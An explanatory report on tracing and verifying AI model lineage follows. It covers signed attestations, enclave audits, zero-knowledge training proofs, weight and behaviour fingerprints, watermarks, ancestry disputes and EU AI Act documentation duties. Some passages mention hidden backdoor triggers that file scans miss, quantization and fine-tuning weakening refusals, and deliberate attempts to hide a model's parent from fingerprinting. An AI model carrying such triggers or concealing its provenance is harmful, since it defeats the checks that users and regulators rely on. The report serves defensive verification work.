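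The opposing position is that S should be listed as a dependency in Q's build provenance. SLSA's wording supports this, since it counts everything a build fetches as a dependency, and the quantization software had to fetch S.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a third design, a chain of attestations in which each contains the hash of the one before. The chain runs from training data to weights, quantization, deployment and finally each answer the model gives. The quantized model's attestation would also contain the original model's hash and the size of the rounding errors in each layer, so that unusually large errors could reveal tampering.

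This draft would tie Q to S more tightly than the other two positions, but it has several problems:

- Each attestation has one predecessor, and M has two parents.
- There is no separate stage for fine-tuning, so S's link to M has no obvious place.
- The size of the rounding errors is a poor guide to behaviour, as Kaya's comparison with random errors showed.
- If S's maker corrected a mistake in S's attestation, Q's would still point to the old version.

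The draft is also one person's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and that version expired in October 2026. CoSAI has a similar aim. The second of its three maturity levels involves chaining a model's signature to those of its dependencies, though it doesn't settle on a format.

The simplest solution is to put the hash of S's weights in both Q's bill and its build provenance, and sign both. That hash won't change, however many attestations people later add to S. The quantizer writes the bill and the build service writes the provenance, so if the bill named S but the service had fetched another model, the hospital would see the conflict.

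None of these designs would make SLSA's guarantees pass down the chain. SLSA rates how well each build was protected, and Q's rating covers only the build that made Q. Q could earn a high rating on a secure service even if S's maker had fine-tuned S on an unprotected laptop. This rule is sensible because otherwise Q's maker could not improve Q's rating until the makers of all its ancestors had improved theirs. But it means the hospital has to check the build records of S, M, F1, F2, T and B separately.

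SLSA's *dependency provenance* draft would record which direct dependency brought in each indirect one. This suits ordinary software, where installing one package often installs others it needs. The draft would probably miss most of Q's ancestors, because S runs without M and downloading S doesn't download M. It also leaves checking dependencies' own provenance to a later version.

### Why a signed model may not be trustworthy

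If Q's signature is valid, somebody who could sign as the quantizer signed those exact files. Before the hospital can trust Q on that basis, four more things have to be true:

1. The signer was the quantizer and not somebody who had stolen its key or account.
2. Nobody altered the files before the quantizer signed them.
3. The quantizer's statements about Q are true.
4. Those statements cover the risks that matter to the hospital.

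NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so if an insider changed a model between training and signing, the altered files would get a valid signature. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, with a second signature at publication.

The third can fail without anyone lying. T's maker could sign a true statement that doctors had answered all 20,000 of its dosage questions. It could also sign, in good faith, a statement that the patients' weights were accurate, despite the 70 kg entries. A signature also doesn't reveal omissions. If Cursor had signed its original announcement of Composer 2, the signature would have been valid even though the announcement didn't mention Kimi.

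CoSAI recognises that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It recommends a "claimant model", in which users decide whose statements to believe and trust an author less after a false one. Signatures help because an author can't easily deny having made a signed statement. But an author loses trust only if somebody discovers the falsehood, and a false statement about private training data could go unnoticed for years.

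Signing a model does not make its producer "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when the model fails, although CoSAI claims that it does. A signature could help a producer show that somebody else had altered the model, but if the signed model was itself faulty, the signature would help an injured patient prove who released it.

### Checking claims before admitting a model

An organisation can at least refuse models that arrive without evidence. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that examines every model before it enters a system for training or deployment. The gate looks for two sets of signed claims. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment and settings. Release claims include the file format, scan results and the permissions the model needs. The gate then allows the model, blocks it or quarantines it for a person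 to examine.

In one example, a team downloads a checkpoint from a public hub. The checkpoint has no signing identity, and its format can run hidden code when loaded. A gate scans the files, quarantines the model and records what is missing. The team could then ask for a signed copy in a safer format.

The gate can check some facts directly, such as whether a file's format allows it to run code. For others, it can confirm only that somebody signed a claim. It could check that T's record listed a dataset and a hash, but not that T's maker had trained it on that dataset. The hospital would still have to trust the signers, the scanners and the people who wrote the gate's rules. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that scanning files can't reliably find hidden triggers in a model's behaviour.

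Tan and colleagues' work is a position paper and reports no measurements, so nobody can yet say how the gate's running time depends on model size. Hashing and scanning should take longer for bigger files, but they don't require running the model. They plan to measure coverage as the share of attack steps that set off at least one rule. They also plan to count false alarms, which matters just as much, because a gate that quarantined everything would get a perfect coverage score.

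### Running tests inside secure hardware

A signed test result depends on the tester's honesty. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, reduce this dependence by running the test in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. A test of Q would go as follows:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image, and the hardware signs a measurement of that image.
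2. The quantizer and the auditor check the measurement. The quantizer then sends Q in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the test code and questions the same way.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the score.
4. The hardware signs an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of Q, the test code and the questions. A public log stores it.

The auditor can test the model without seeing its weights or showing the quantizer the questions. If the hospital used Q through a hosted service, the enclave could also attest that each answer came from the tested model.

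Schnabl and colleagues include a preparatory step that matters even more for lineage, in which the enclave can quantize a model and sign the hashes of the input and output files. This would give the hospital direct evidence that Q came from S, which neither hash could provide alone.

They suggest that this link can convince people that testing the quantized model is a valid approximation of testing the original. That goes too far, because an enclave would also have attested Kadadekar's quantized builds, whose refusals had collapsed.

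The researchers ran three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 prompts for each:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, graphics card | 202 | $0.12 |

The first three rows are for a 4-bit copy, and the last is for a 16-bit one. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the graphics card. At the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics card. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure is for four cores without an enclave.

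Most of that gap comes from using ordinary processors. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, though it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on secure graphics cards to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. They measured only one size of model, so their results don't show how the cost grows with model size. The secure graphics cards available at the time couldn't work together, which ruled out the largest models.

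Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. Researchers have broken into several kinds of enclave, for instance by analysing patterns in encrypted memory. Running the same test on hardware from two companies would make a false result harder to produce, but would also give an attacker two chances to steal the weights or the questions. An enclave also can't improve a bad test. If none of the questions involve children, the attestation will accurately record a high score for a model that recommends adult doses for them.

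### Proving what a model was trained on

Secure hardware can tie a score to a model, but the hospital would also like proof of how S was trained. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), an early paper on this problem, defines a "proof of training data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights.

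They suggested two checks. In the first, the developer commits to a random seed before training, so it can't search afterwards for one that fits a false account of the training. The second works because a model temporarily does unusually well on examples it was just trained on. If S's maker claimed to have trained it on certain answers just before saving a checkpoint, that checkpoint should predict those answers better than similar ones it wasn't trained on.

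These checks caught a wide range of attempts to cheat, including all known attacks on an earlier scheme called proof of learning. But this experimental evidence can't rule out an attack that nobody has thought of. The verifier also has to see the examples it checks, which is a problem if they are patients' records. The method works with most of the training procedures then in use for large models.

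### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. The basic idea is to turn the calculation into equations between polynomials and check them at a random point. For example, (x + 1)(x + 2) = x² + 3x + 2, and at x = 1,000 both sides are 1,003,002. If a developer falsely claimed that the product was x² + 3x + 3, that expression would give 1,003,003 instead. Two different quadratics can agree at no more than two values of x, so a random choice from an enormous range will almost certainly expose a false claim.

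*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to fine-tuning with adapters. The developer first publishes commitments, which fix the numbers without revealing them. The proof then covers each step of training, from the model's predictions to the changes in the adapter's weights. For operations that are hard to write as polynomials, the proof shows that each result appears in the right lookup table.

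Checking the proof is fast, but producing it is slow. These are the times for a single training example, on one high-end graphics card:

| Task | Llama 3.2 3B | OPT 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the proof | 122 seconds | 249 seconds |
| Producing the commitments | 156 seconds | 554 seconds |
| Checking the proof | 1.9 seconds | 3.7 seconds |

Computing time doesn't depend on model size alone. Commitments for Llama 2 13B took 304 seconds, a little over half as long as for OPT 13B. If T were a 3-billion-parameter model, proving one pass through its 20,000 dosage questions at these speeds would take about 64 days on one card. For a model like OPT 13B, it would take about 186 days. A developer could divide the work among many cards, but the proof would still take far more computation than the fine-tuning.

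*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to the choice of data. The developer hashes every training example, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the developer prove that an example belongs to the committed dataset by supplying a short list of hashes, which would contain about 15 for T's 20,000 questions. Each training step gets a proof that it used examples from the dataset and followed the declared settings. The software combines these into one proof of about 4 MB, which a laptop can check in less than a fifth of a second.

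Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 seconds per step for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size, with 64 examples in each step. At the faster speed, proving T's training would take about an hour and a half instead of 64 days. The difference is surprisingly large, especially since their adapters changed more parts of the model than those of Liao and colleagues. More graphics cards and different settings could explain some of it. But Akgül and colleagues don't name their base model or give its size, so their proving times can't be related to model size. For now, the slower figures behind the 64-day estimate are the safer basis for planning.

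Both methods prove something narrower than "T was trained properly". The proof starts from a given set of weights and doesn't show how they were made, so it wouldn't reveal a hidden trigger in B. Users must also trust the cryptography and the software that implements it. The proof doesn't check whether the dataset is accurate, either. Akgül and colleagues can prove, for example, that no more than 5% of the examples were medical, but someone had to label the medical examples first. A proof of T's training would be valid even though the file gave 70 kg as the weight of a four-year-old.

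The gap is wider for S. A proof could show that S's maker started from M and trained on 52,000 particular answers, but not that T wrote them. Showing that would take a second set of proofs, or an enclave's attestations, covering the moment T generated each answer.

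## Testing a claimed lineage on the model itself

Developers have to create proofs and attestations while making a model. If the maker of S kept no records, the hospital can still examine the models themselves for signs of a relationship. A fingerprint is a measurement of a model's weights or behaviour used for this purpose. The hospital has Q's file and could compare its weights with B's, but a customer who used Q through a website could compare only the models' answers.

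### Comparing weights

The Model Provenance Kit is the free tool that Cisco published alongside its definition of a provenance link. It needs the suspect model's weights, and either another model's weights or a stored fingerprint to compare them with. The kit looks at the two architectures first. If they don't settle the matter, it measures five features of the weights and combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

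| Signal | What the kit compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How close selected tokens are to one another in each model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens |
| Embedding norm distribution | The spread of sizes among those embeddings, which partly reflects how common each word was in training |
| Norm layer fingerprint | Small layers that keep the model's numbers in a stable range and change little in fine-tuning |
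| Layer energy profile | How the overall size of the weights rises and falls from the first layer to the last |
| Weight-value cosine | The weights in a sample of matching layers |

Cisco leaves tokenizers out of the score because separately trained models often share one, as StableLM and Pythia do.

According to its documentation, Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* has a shortcut that counts two models as a "Confirmed Match" if their configuration files match closely enough, whatever their weights look like. This is hard to reconcile with Cisco's own definition, under which a shared architecture isn't a link. Users who want evidence about weights can read the separate identity score, which uses only the five signals.

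Cisco tested the kit on 55 related pairs and 56 unrelated ones. Help Net Security reports a precision of 98.1% (the share of reported matches that were correct) and a recall of 94.6% (the share of related pairs it found). With four errors in total, those percentages correspond to 52 correct matches, three missed links and one false match. Cisco says all four errors involved extreme changes to a model's structure or vocabulary, which explains the missed links better than it does the false match.

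One false match in 56 is a rate of 1.8%, but the true rate could be much higher. If it were 8%, a test of 56 unrelated pairs would still produce no more than one false match about 5% of the time. Cisco's database holds about 150 base models. If Q were unrelated to all of them, comparing it with each would produce about three false matches at a rate of 1.8% and 12 at a rate of 8%. In practice, the kit compares only models of similar size and lists at most three matches unless the user asks for more, but every match it lists could still be false.

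The measured rate is probably also too flattering, because Cisco used the same 111 pairs to decide how much each signal should count.

### A statistical test of independence

The kit's score doesn't include the probability that a match is a coincidence. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) calculate this probability for the narrower question of whether two models started training from separately chosen random weights.

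Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which do the same kind of calculation with different weights. Their order is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect unit 1 in one model to resemble unit 1 in a model trained separately. Fine-tuning changes the units but normally keeps their order, so unit 1 in a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 1 in its parent.

The test finds each unit's closest counterpart in the other model and checks how well their positions agree. Four units have 24 possible orders, so two unrelated models would agree perfectly by chance one time in 24. With thousands of units in each of 32 layers, strong agreement practically never happens by chance.

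Zhu and colleagues tried this test on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. The test identified all 69 related pairs, and the probability of coincidence was often too small for a computer's standard number format to represent. The related models included Llemma, a descendant of Llama 2 that had been trained on another 750 billion tokens.

They also trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starting weights. The tests gave no real sign that these models were related. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, and 16 independent tests of unrelated models would produce at least one that low about a third of the time.

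The exact test requires two models with the same architecture, and someone who wanted to hide a relationship could defeat it. A more robust version works across different architectures and withstands many attempts to hide a relationship. It doesn't guarantee exact probabilities, though its results on 141 unrelated pairs were consistent with them. It also identified the layers Meta probably kept from Llama 3.1 8B when it cut that model down to make Llama 3.2 3B.

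Neither version can distinguish a parent from a sibling. The hospital would find that Q is related to T, since both descend from B, but this wouldn't show that S had trained on T's text.

### Comparing behaviour

If a company keeps a model's weights secret, outsiders have to work from its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give a suspect model and its supposed parent the same random prompts and count how often both continue with the same token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so they also compare the suspect with a set of control models. They report a link only if the suspect agrees with its supposed parent significantly more often than with any control.

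Suppose Q agrees with B on 420 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 350. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would appear less than once in 1,000 tests, so the method would report a link.

The researchers tried this on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the links the test reported were correct, and it found 80–90% of the real links.

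With more prompts, the test found more of the real links, but a larger share of the links it reported were false. Suppose two medical models with no common ancestor agree on 36% of prompts because they trained on similar textbooks, while the closest control agrees on 34.5%. With 1,000 prompts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 24% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, that probability falls to about 1%, so the test reports a link even though the extra similarity comes from the textbooks and not from ancestry.

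The choice of controls therefore matters a lot. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the reported links in the more varied of their two collections were correct. To test Q, the hospital should include other medical models among the controls.

Comparing outputs can also make a close relative look distant. When Zhu and colleagues compared models' next-token probabilities, CodeLlama was further from its parent, Llama 2, than two separately trained models were.

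VAIL, the firm that worked with Cisco on the study of Nemotron and Qwen, measures behaviour in more detail. According to Chang and colleagues, its software feeds a model fixed tokens and reads the logits, the raw scores for every possible next token. It uses these to build a simplified linear version of the model's calculation, then reduces that to a list of numbers to compare with another model's. Many hosted services don't reveal logits, so VAIL's method often needs a downloadable model too. The test in *Stemma* (2026) needs logits from the supposed parent but only text replies from the suspect. It assumes that nobody has altered those replies to avoid detection.

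### Testing the change from parent to child

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, test whether the difference between two models looks like the result of fine-tuning. They need the weights of both models, the weights from which the parent's own training started, and some test inputs. From these they construct an artificial "evolution model":

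θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

Here θ_P is the weights of the supposed parent, θ_C those of the supposed child, and θ₀ the parent's starting weights. The evolution model is meant to hold the knowledge that the child lost or changed. If C really came from P, the parent's knowledge should equal what the child still has plus what the evolution model holds:

K_P(P) = K_P(C) + K_P(Δ)

K_P stands for knowledge of what the parent learned, which the researchers estimate from each model's responses.

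The weights alone provide no evidence here, because a model's weights and those of its evolution model have the same sum whether or not the model descends from the parent. Suppose one weight was 0.20 when the parent's training began, 1.00 when it ended and 1.10 in the child. The evolution model's weight is 0.20 + 1.00 − 1.10 = 0.10, and adding the child's 1.10 gives 1.20. For an unrelated model with a weight of −0.70, the evolution model's weight would be 1.90, and the sum would again be 1.20. The test therefore depends entirely on whether the responses add up.

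In practice they don't add up exactly. Shang and colleagues therefore train a small network, Φ, on known parents and children to combine the two sets of responses. The score is:

S = sim(h_P, Φ(h_C, h_Δ))

Each h is a list of numbers summarising one model's responses, and sim measures how closely two lists match.

The method found 97% of true links in a family descended from Llama 3.1 8B and wrongly accepted 2% of false ones. For a Qwen2.5 1.5B family, the figures were 99% and 1%. Both families were small, with 22 and 49 fine-tuned children. Llama's original random weights weren't available, so the researchers used the finished Llama 3.1 8B as the starting point and tested links between its fine-tunes and their children.

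Scores also fell with each generation. Among one group of image classifiers, they were typically 0.83–0.88 for a parent, 0.54–0.57 for a grandparent, 0.39–0.45 for a great-grandparent and below 0.2 for unrelated models. This decline could help distinguish a parent from an earlier ancestor, which Zhu and colleagues' test can't do.

Under the paper's theorem, a model must satisfy the knowledge equation to be a fine-tuned child. Failing the equation therefore rules a model out, but satisfying it doesn't confirm descent. The proof also includes an argument that a non-descendant can't satisfy the equation, because its weights don't differ from the parent's in the way that fine-tuning produces. That is close to assuming the conclusion. The low rates of false links are better evidence that non-descendants fail the equation, at least for the families tested.

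### The Nemotron and Qwen study

In August 2026, Chang and colleagues checked whether fingerprints agree with the lineage NVIDIA had already documented for its Nemotron models. NVIDIA built some of these models on Qwen's weights, some on Llama's, and others on its own.

The researchers applied the weight score from Cisco's kit to a catalogue of 184 models, including 37 Nemotrons, and VAIL's behavioural fingerprints to a catalogue of 1,159 models, including 46 Nemotrons. They defined a model's neighbourhood as its 15 closest models in Cisco's catalogue or its 100 closest in VAIL's, about 8% of each catalogue. They then calculated enrichment by dividing Qwen's average share of these neighbourhoods by its share of the catalogue. In VAIL's catalogue, for example, Qwen models made up 14.9% of all models but 28.1% of the neighbours of Qwen-based Nemotrons, an enrichment of 1.89.

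| Models whose neighbours they counted | Qwen enrichment, Cisco (95% interval) | Qwen enrichment, VAIL (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All Nemotrons | 1.27 (0.99–1.56) | 1.46 (1.15–1.76) |
| Nemotrons built on Qwen | 1.74 (1.46–2.02) | 1.89 (1.53–2.24) |
| Google's models | 0.81 (0.40–1.21) | 1.00 (0.88–1.14) |
| Meta's models | 0.30 (0.00–0.60) | 0.15 (0.06–0.28) |

A value of 1 means Qwen is as common among the neighbours as in the whole catalogue. Both methods give the Qwen-based Nemotrons values clearly above 1. Cisco's result for all Nemotrons is inconclusive because its interval includes 1.

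The researchers also predicted that Qwen would be most common near the Nemotrons built on Qwen, less common near those built on NVIDIA's own weights, and least common near those built on Llama. Qwen's average shares followed that order, at 20.9%, 11.9% and 0.0% in Cisco's catalogue and 28.1%, 20.4% and 3.9% in VAIL's. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffled the three labels among the Nemotrons 100,000 times and measured the strength of the order each time with the Jonckheere–Terpstra statistic. The p-values were 0.00001 for Cisco and 0.00002 for VAIL, which by their formula means that no shuffle gave an order as strong as the real one in Cisco's catalogue and only one did in VAIL's.

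These are averages, and individual models varied widely. Among a Nemotron's 100 closest neighbours, VAIL found from 0 to 54 Qwen models when the Nemotron was based on Qwen, and from 1 to 38 when it was built on NVIDIA's own weights, so a Nemotron with 25 Qwen neighbours could belong to either group.

Chang and colleagues conclude only that the fingerprints are consistent with NVIDIA's documentation. They don't reconstruct any model's training, link any particular pair of models, or show where the training data came from or whether Alibaba has any access to a running Nemotron. The researchers selected the models in both catalogues, and they caution that the enrichment values may not hold for open models in general. They add that the intervals may understate the uncertainty because many Nemotrons are variants of one another. They also note that Google's and Meta's models have no documented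 descent from Qwen's weights but may have undisclosed connections.

### Why similar models may not be parent and child

Someone who finds a match might reason as follows:

1. Q resembles B far more than unrelated models usually do.
2. Only descent could make two models so similar.
3. So Q descends from B.

Step 2 is often false. Similar training data can make separately trained models behave alike, as with the two medical models. A shared teacher can too, which may be why the Nemotrons built on NVIDIA's own weights behaved more like Qwen than expected from the catalogue. A shared tokenizer can distort any comparison that counts it. Comparing weights avoids many of these problems. For example, Zhu and colleagues detected no link between the weights of two OLMo models trained on the same data.

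Even when the weights show a relationship, they don't show its direction. The similarity between Q and B is the same number whichever came first, and two fine-tunes of B also resemble each other. The weight that was 1.00 in B, 1.10 in F1 and 0.95 in F2 was 1.04 in the merged model M. M is therefore 0.04 from B, 0.06 from F1 and 0.09 from F2, so a search for the closest model would return M's grandparent instead of either parent. With many weights, the result can be different but still misleading. If F1 and F2 had each moved the same distance from B in unrelated directions, M would be closest to F1, but still closer to B than to F2.

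The value of a match also depends on how likely a relationship was beforehand. Suppose the hospital compares an undocumented model with 150 base models, two of which are its ancestors. At the rates Cisco measured, it can expect 1.9 true matches and 2.6 false ones, so a match is more likely to be false than true. Now suppose F1's maker already suspects one particular model and puts the chance of a relationship at 50%. A match would raise that chance to about 98%. Cisco's precision was that high partly because half of its test pairs were related, which is rarely true in a search.

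| Test | Access to the suspect | Access to the supposed parent | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Weights | Weights or a stored fingerprint | Which model came first, or whether both share an ancestor |
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | Weights | The same |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Text replies | Text replies, plus control models | Whether similar training data caused it |
| VAIL | Logits | Logits | Whether shared data or a shared teacher caused it |
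| *Stemma* | Text replies | Logits | Which model came first |
| Shang and colleagues | Weights | Weights, starting weights and test inputs | Whether a non-descendant could also pass |

A match is a good reason to ask a developer for records, but statistical similarity alone is not proof of a link under Cisco's own evidence standard. The absence of a match also proves little, because heavy retraining can weaken a fingerprint by accident and people can weaken one deliberately. In tests by Shang and colleagues, strong enough attempts to hide a model's parent reduced detection but often damaged the model too.

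### Marks that each contributor adds

Developers can make descent easier to test by hiding a mark in a model's weights before releasing it. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) describes a method that lets every contributor in a chain add a separate mark. A contributor's secret key selects groups of weights and gives each weight a plus or minus sign. Each group's total represents one bit of the mark, which is 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise.

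Suppose F1's key selects the weights 0.12, 0.37, −0.21 and 0.05, with the signs plus, minus, plus and minus. The total is 0.12 − 0.37 − 0.21 − 0.05 = −0.51, which represents a 0. To store a 1 with a safety margin of 0.5, the software has to raise the total by 1.01, or about 0.25 per weight. With larger groups, each weight needs to change much less. Later fine-tuning may alter many of the weights, but the bit survives as long as the total stays positive.

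To check a mark, a verifier needs the suspect model's weights and the contributor's key, but not the parent model. Zhang and colleagues built chains with three rounds of fine-tuning and four 32-bit marks, using models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. They recovered every bit, whereas marks from two older methods faded. After they quantized the largest model to 4 bits, at least 90% of the bits in each mark were still correct.

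A mark passed if at least 24 of its 32 bits were correct. When 50 wrong keys were tried on each of the four marks, one of the 200 trials passed. That rate of 0.5% is close to the 0.35% expected from random guessing.

The marks don't show the order of the contributions or how the models connect. Finding marks from both F1 and F2 in Q would suggest a merge, but Zhang and colleagues tested chains of fine-tunes, not merges. Someone who had contributed nothing useful could also add a mark to a copy of Q and claim credit. A dated signature on the original release would help show who came first.

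### Disputes over undisclosed parents

In January 2024, a model called Miqu-70B leaked online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said it was an old model that the company had retrained from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed that its weights were not independent of Llama 2 70B's. Their test couldn't show which model came first, so the order rests on Mensch's account.

Outsiders couldn't run such a test on Cursor's Composer 2 because they didn't have its weights, so the case depended on Cursor confirming that it had used Kimi. Cursor's defence was about how much Kimi had contributed, which a fingerprint can't measure.

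In July 2025, an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI similarly claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. The group compared how the spread of certain weights changed from layer to layer in the two models, and reported a correlation of 0.927. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied making the model by further training another company's model, and said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

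The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two sequences that both rise steadily will correlate strongly. If the spread in four successive layers is 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7 in one model and 2.0, 2.3, 2.9 and 3.3 in another, the correlation is 0.99. HonestAGI's figure would be persuasive only if unrelated models of similar design rarely scored as high. Huawei could answer the accusation more convincingly by letting an independent examiner see Pangu's early checkpoints and training logs, which should trace back to random weights if Huawei trained the model from scratch.

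## What laws and licences require

An outsider can examine a company's training logs only if the company agrees or a law compels it to share them. The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed legal duties to document AI models. These duties cover general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and apply to the "provider", roughly whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Uploading a model to a public hub can count as putting it on the market.

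### Who sees what in the EU

Under Article 53 of the Act, a provider has to:

- keep technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request;
- give information to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Two annexes set out the minimum contents of the documents. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the list for authorities, which includes the training method, the origin of the data and the computing power used. *Annex XII* (European Commission) gives a shorter list for downstream providers. Neither list includes parent models. Test results are listed only in Annex XI, and only for models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones.

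Parent models do have an entry in the *Model Documentation Form*, part of a Code of Practice that providers can follow to show that they comply. The code is voluntary, but a provider who ignores it has to prove compliance in some other way. The Commission also has a template for the public summary. Together, the form and the template distribute the facts that matter for lineage like this:

| Information | Authorities | Downstream providers | Public |
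|---|---|---|---|
| Names of parent models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hash, or other evidence of authenticity | Yes | No | No |
| Models that wrote synthetic training data | Yes | No | Yes, if those models are on the market |
| Broad types of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for design decisions | Yes | No | No |
| Computing power used in training | Yes | No | No |

Authorities must request the information meant for them and give a legal basis, while downstream providers should receive theirs without asking. There is little reason to withhold the hash from downstream providers, because it reveals no trade secrets and they need it to tell exactly which files a name refers to. The entry for parent models covers only general-purpose models that were already on the market, so a developer could omit an unreleased parent.

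The hospital would count as a downstream provider if it built its own system around Q. If it bought a finished system, the seller would receive the information.

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to keep the technical documentation or inform downstream providers, unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission reasons that a model is already transparent if anyone can get its weights, architecture and instructions for use. Providers must still publish the summary, because open weights don't necessarily reveal the training data. Open weights don't reveal a model's parents either, so the template's entry for parents is more useful than it looks. A model doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to get a separate licence.

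### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm WSGR, the Office can demand documents, examine models, request a recall in serious cases, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

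The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July (Cooley, 2026). It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 53* shows the text as of 27 July 2026 and marks no changes to the four duties.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a channel for reports from downstream providers, which might help a company whose supplier won't name a model's parents. But the office has few staff. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 people, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI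 Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. The office will probably concentrate on the largest developers and rarely check the records of a model like Q.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes a provider

The EU AI Act doesn't specify when a modified model counts as a new one with its own provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a person who modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

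A common estimate of training compute is 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens. If B has 10 billion weights and its maker trained it on 2 trillion tokens, the estimate is 1.2 × 10²³ operations and the threshold is 4 × 10²². Fine-tuning adds so little compute that the threshold is practically the same for B's descendants.

| Modification | Assumptions | Operations | How far below the threshold |
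|---|---|---|---|
| B to F1 | 40,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens, used three times | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | About 5,600 times |
| F1 and F2 to M | Three operations per weight | 3 × 10¹⁰ | About 1.3 trillion times |
| S to Q | 512 passages of 2,000 tokens, two operations per weight per token | 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2 million times |

F1's maker would need around 222 million conversations to reach the threshold. T and S are in much the same position, so B's maker is probably the only provider in Q's ancestry. Whether B's maker counts as a provider depends on B's size. With 8 billion weights, B would come to 9.6 × 10²² operations, just under the 10²³ that the Commission uses as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose.

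If Kimi accounted for a quarter of Composer 2's total computing, as Cursor's vice president said, Cursor used three times as much computing as Moonshot had, which is nine times the threshold. Assuming Cursor put the model on the EU market, it would have to publish a training summary and, under the template, name Kimi in it.

F1's maker may not know how much compute was used to train B, since that figure on the documentation form goes only to authorities. The European Commission (2025) lets makers who can't find out or estimate the number instead use a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

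The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the rule would not favour people who modify small models over those who modify large ones, or the reverse. It accepts that few modifications meet the test today but expects more to do so as developers use more compute for them. A compute test is easy to apply, but compute is a poor guide to changes in safety, because even the small fine-tunes that Cao and colleagues made often weakened refusals. The threshold is only an indication, so the Commission could still treat such a change as significant, but fine-tuners have no obvious way to know in advance whether it will.

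### The gap below the threshold

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must document a modification below the threshold. This seems to leave the original provider responsible, unless the modifier releases the model under its own name. But modifiers have no duty to tell the original provider what they did.

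For Q, this means B's maker has to document B, but possibly nobody has to document F1, F2, M, T, S or Q. B's maker may not know that any of them exist. The hospital's supplier could get an accurate document about B that doesn't mention the merge or the 70 kg rule.

If three firms in a row each modify a model using 30% of its original training compute, none passes the one-third threshold, but together they have used 90% as much compute as the original training. Orrick notes that the guidelines don't specify whether even a single firm's repeated modifications count together, and advises firms to keep a running total.

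The gap exists only when ownership changes. If B's maker had quantized B, the Commission would treat the copy as the same model, and B's maker would have to keep one set of documents up to date for both. A lineage record still needs separate entries for the two, because they may refuse different requests.

Orrick suggests that original providers close the gap with contracts that require customers to report modifications, allow audits, and cover any fines they cause. This might work for a company that sells access to a few hundred businesses. It would be much harder for an open model, because such conditions could disqualify the provider from the open-source exemption, and the provider can't audit thousands of users it doesn't know.

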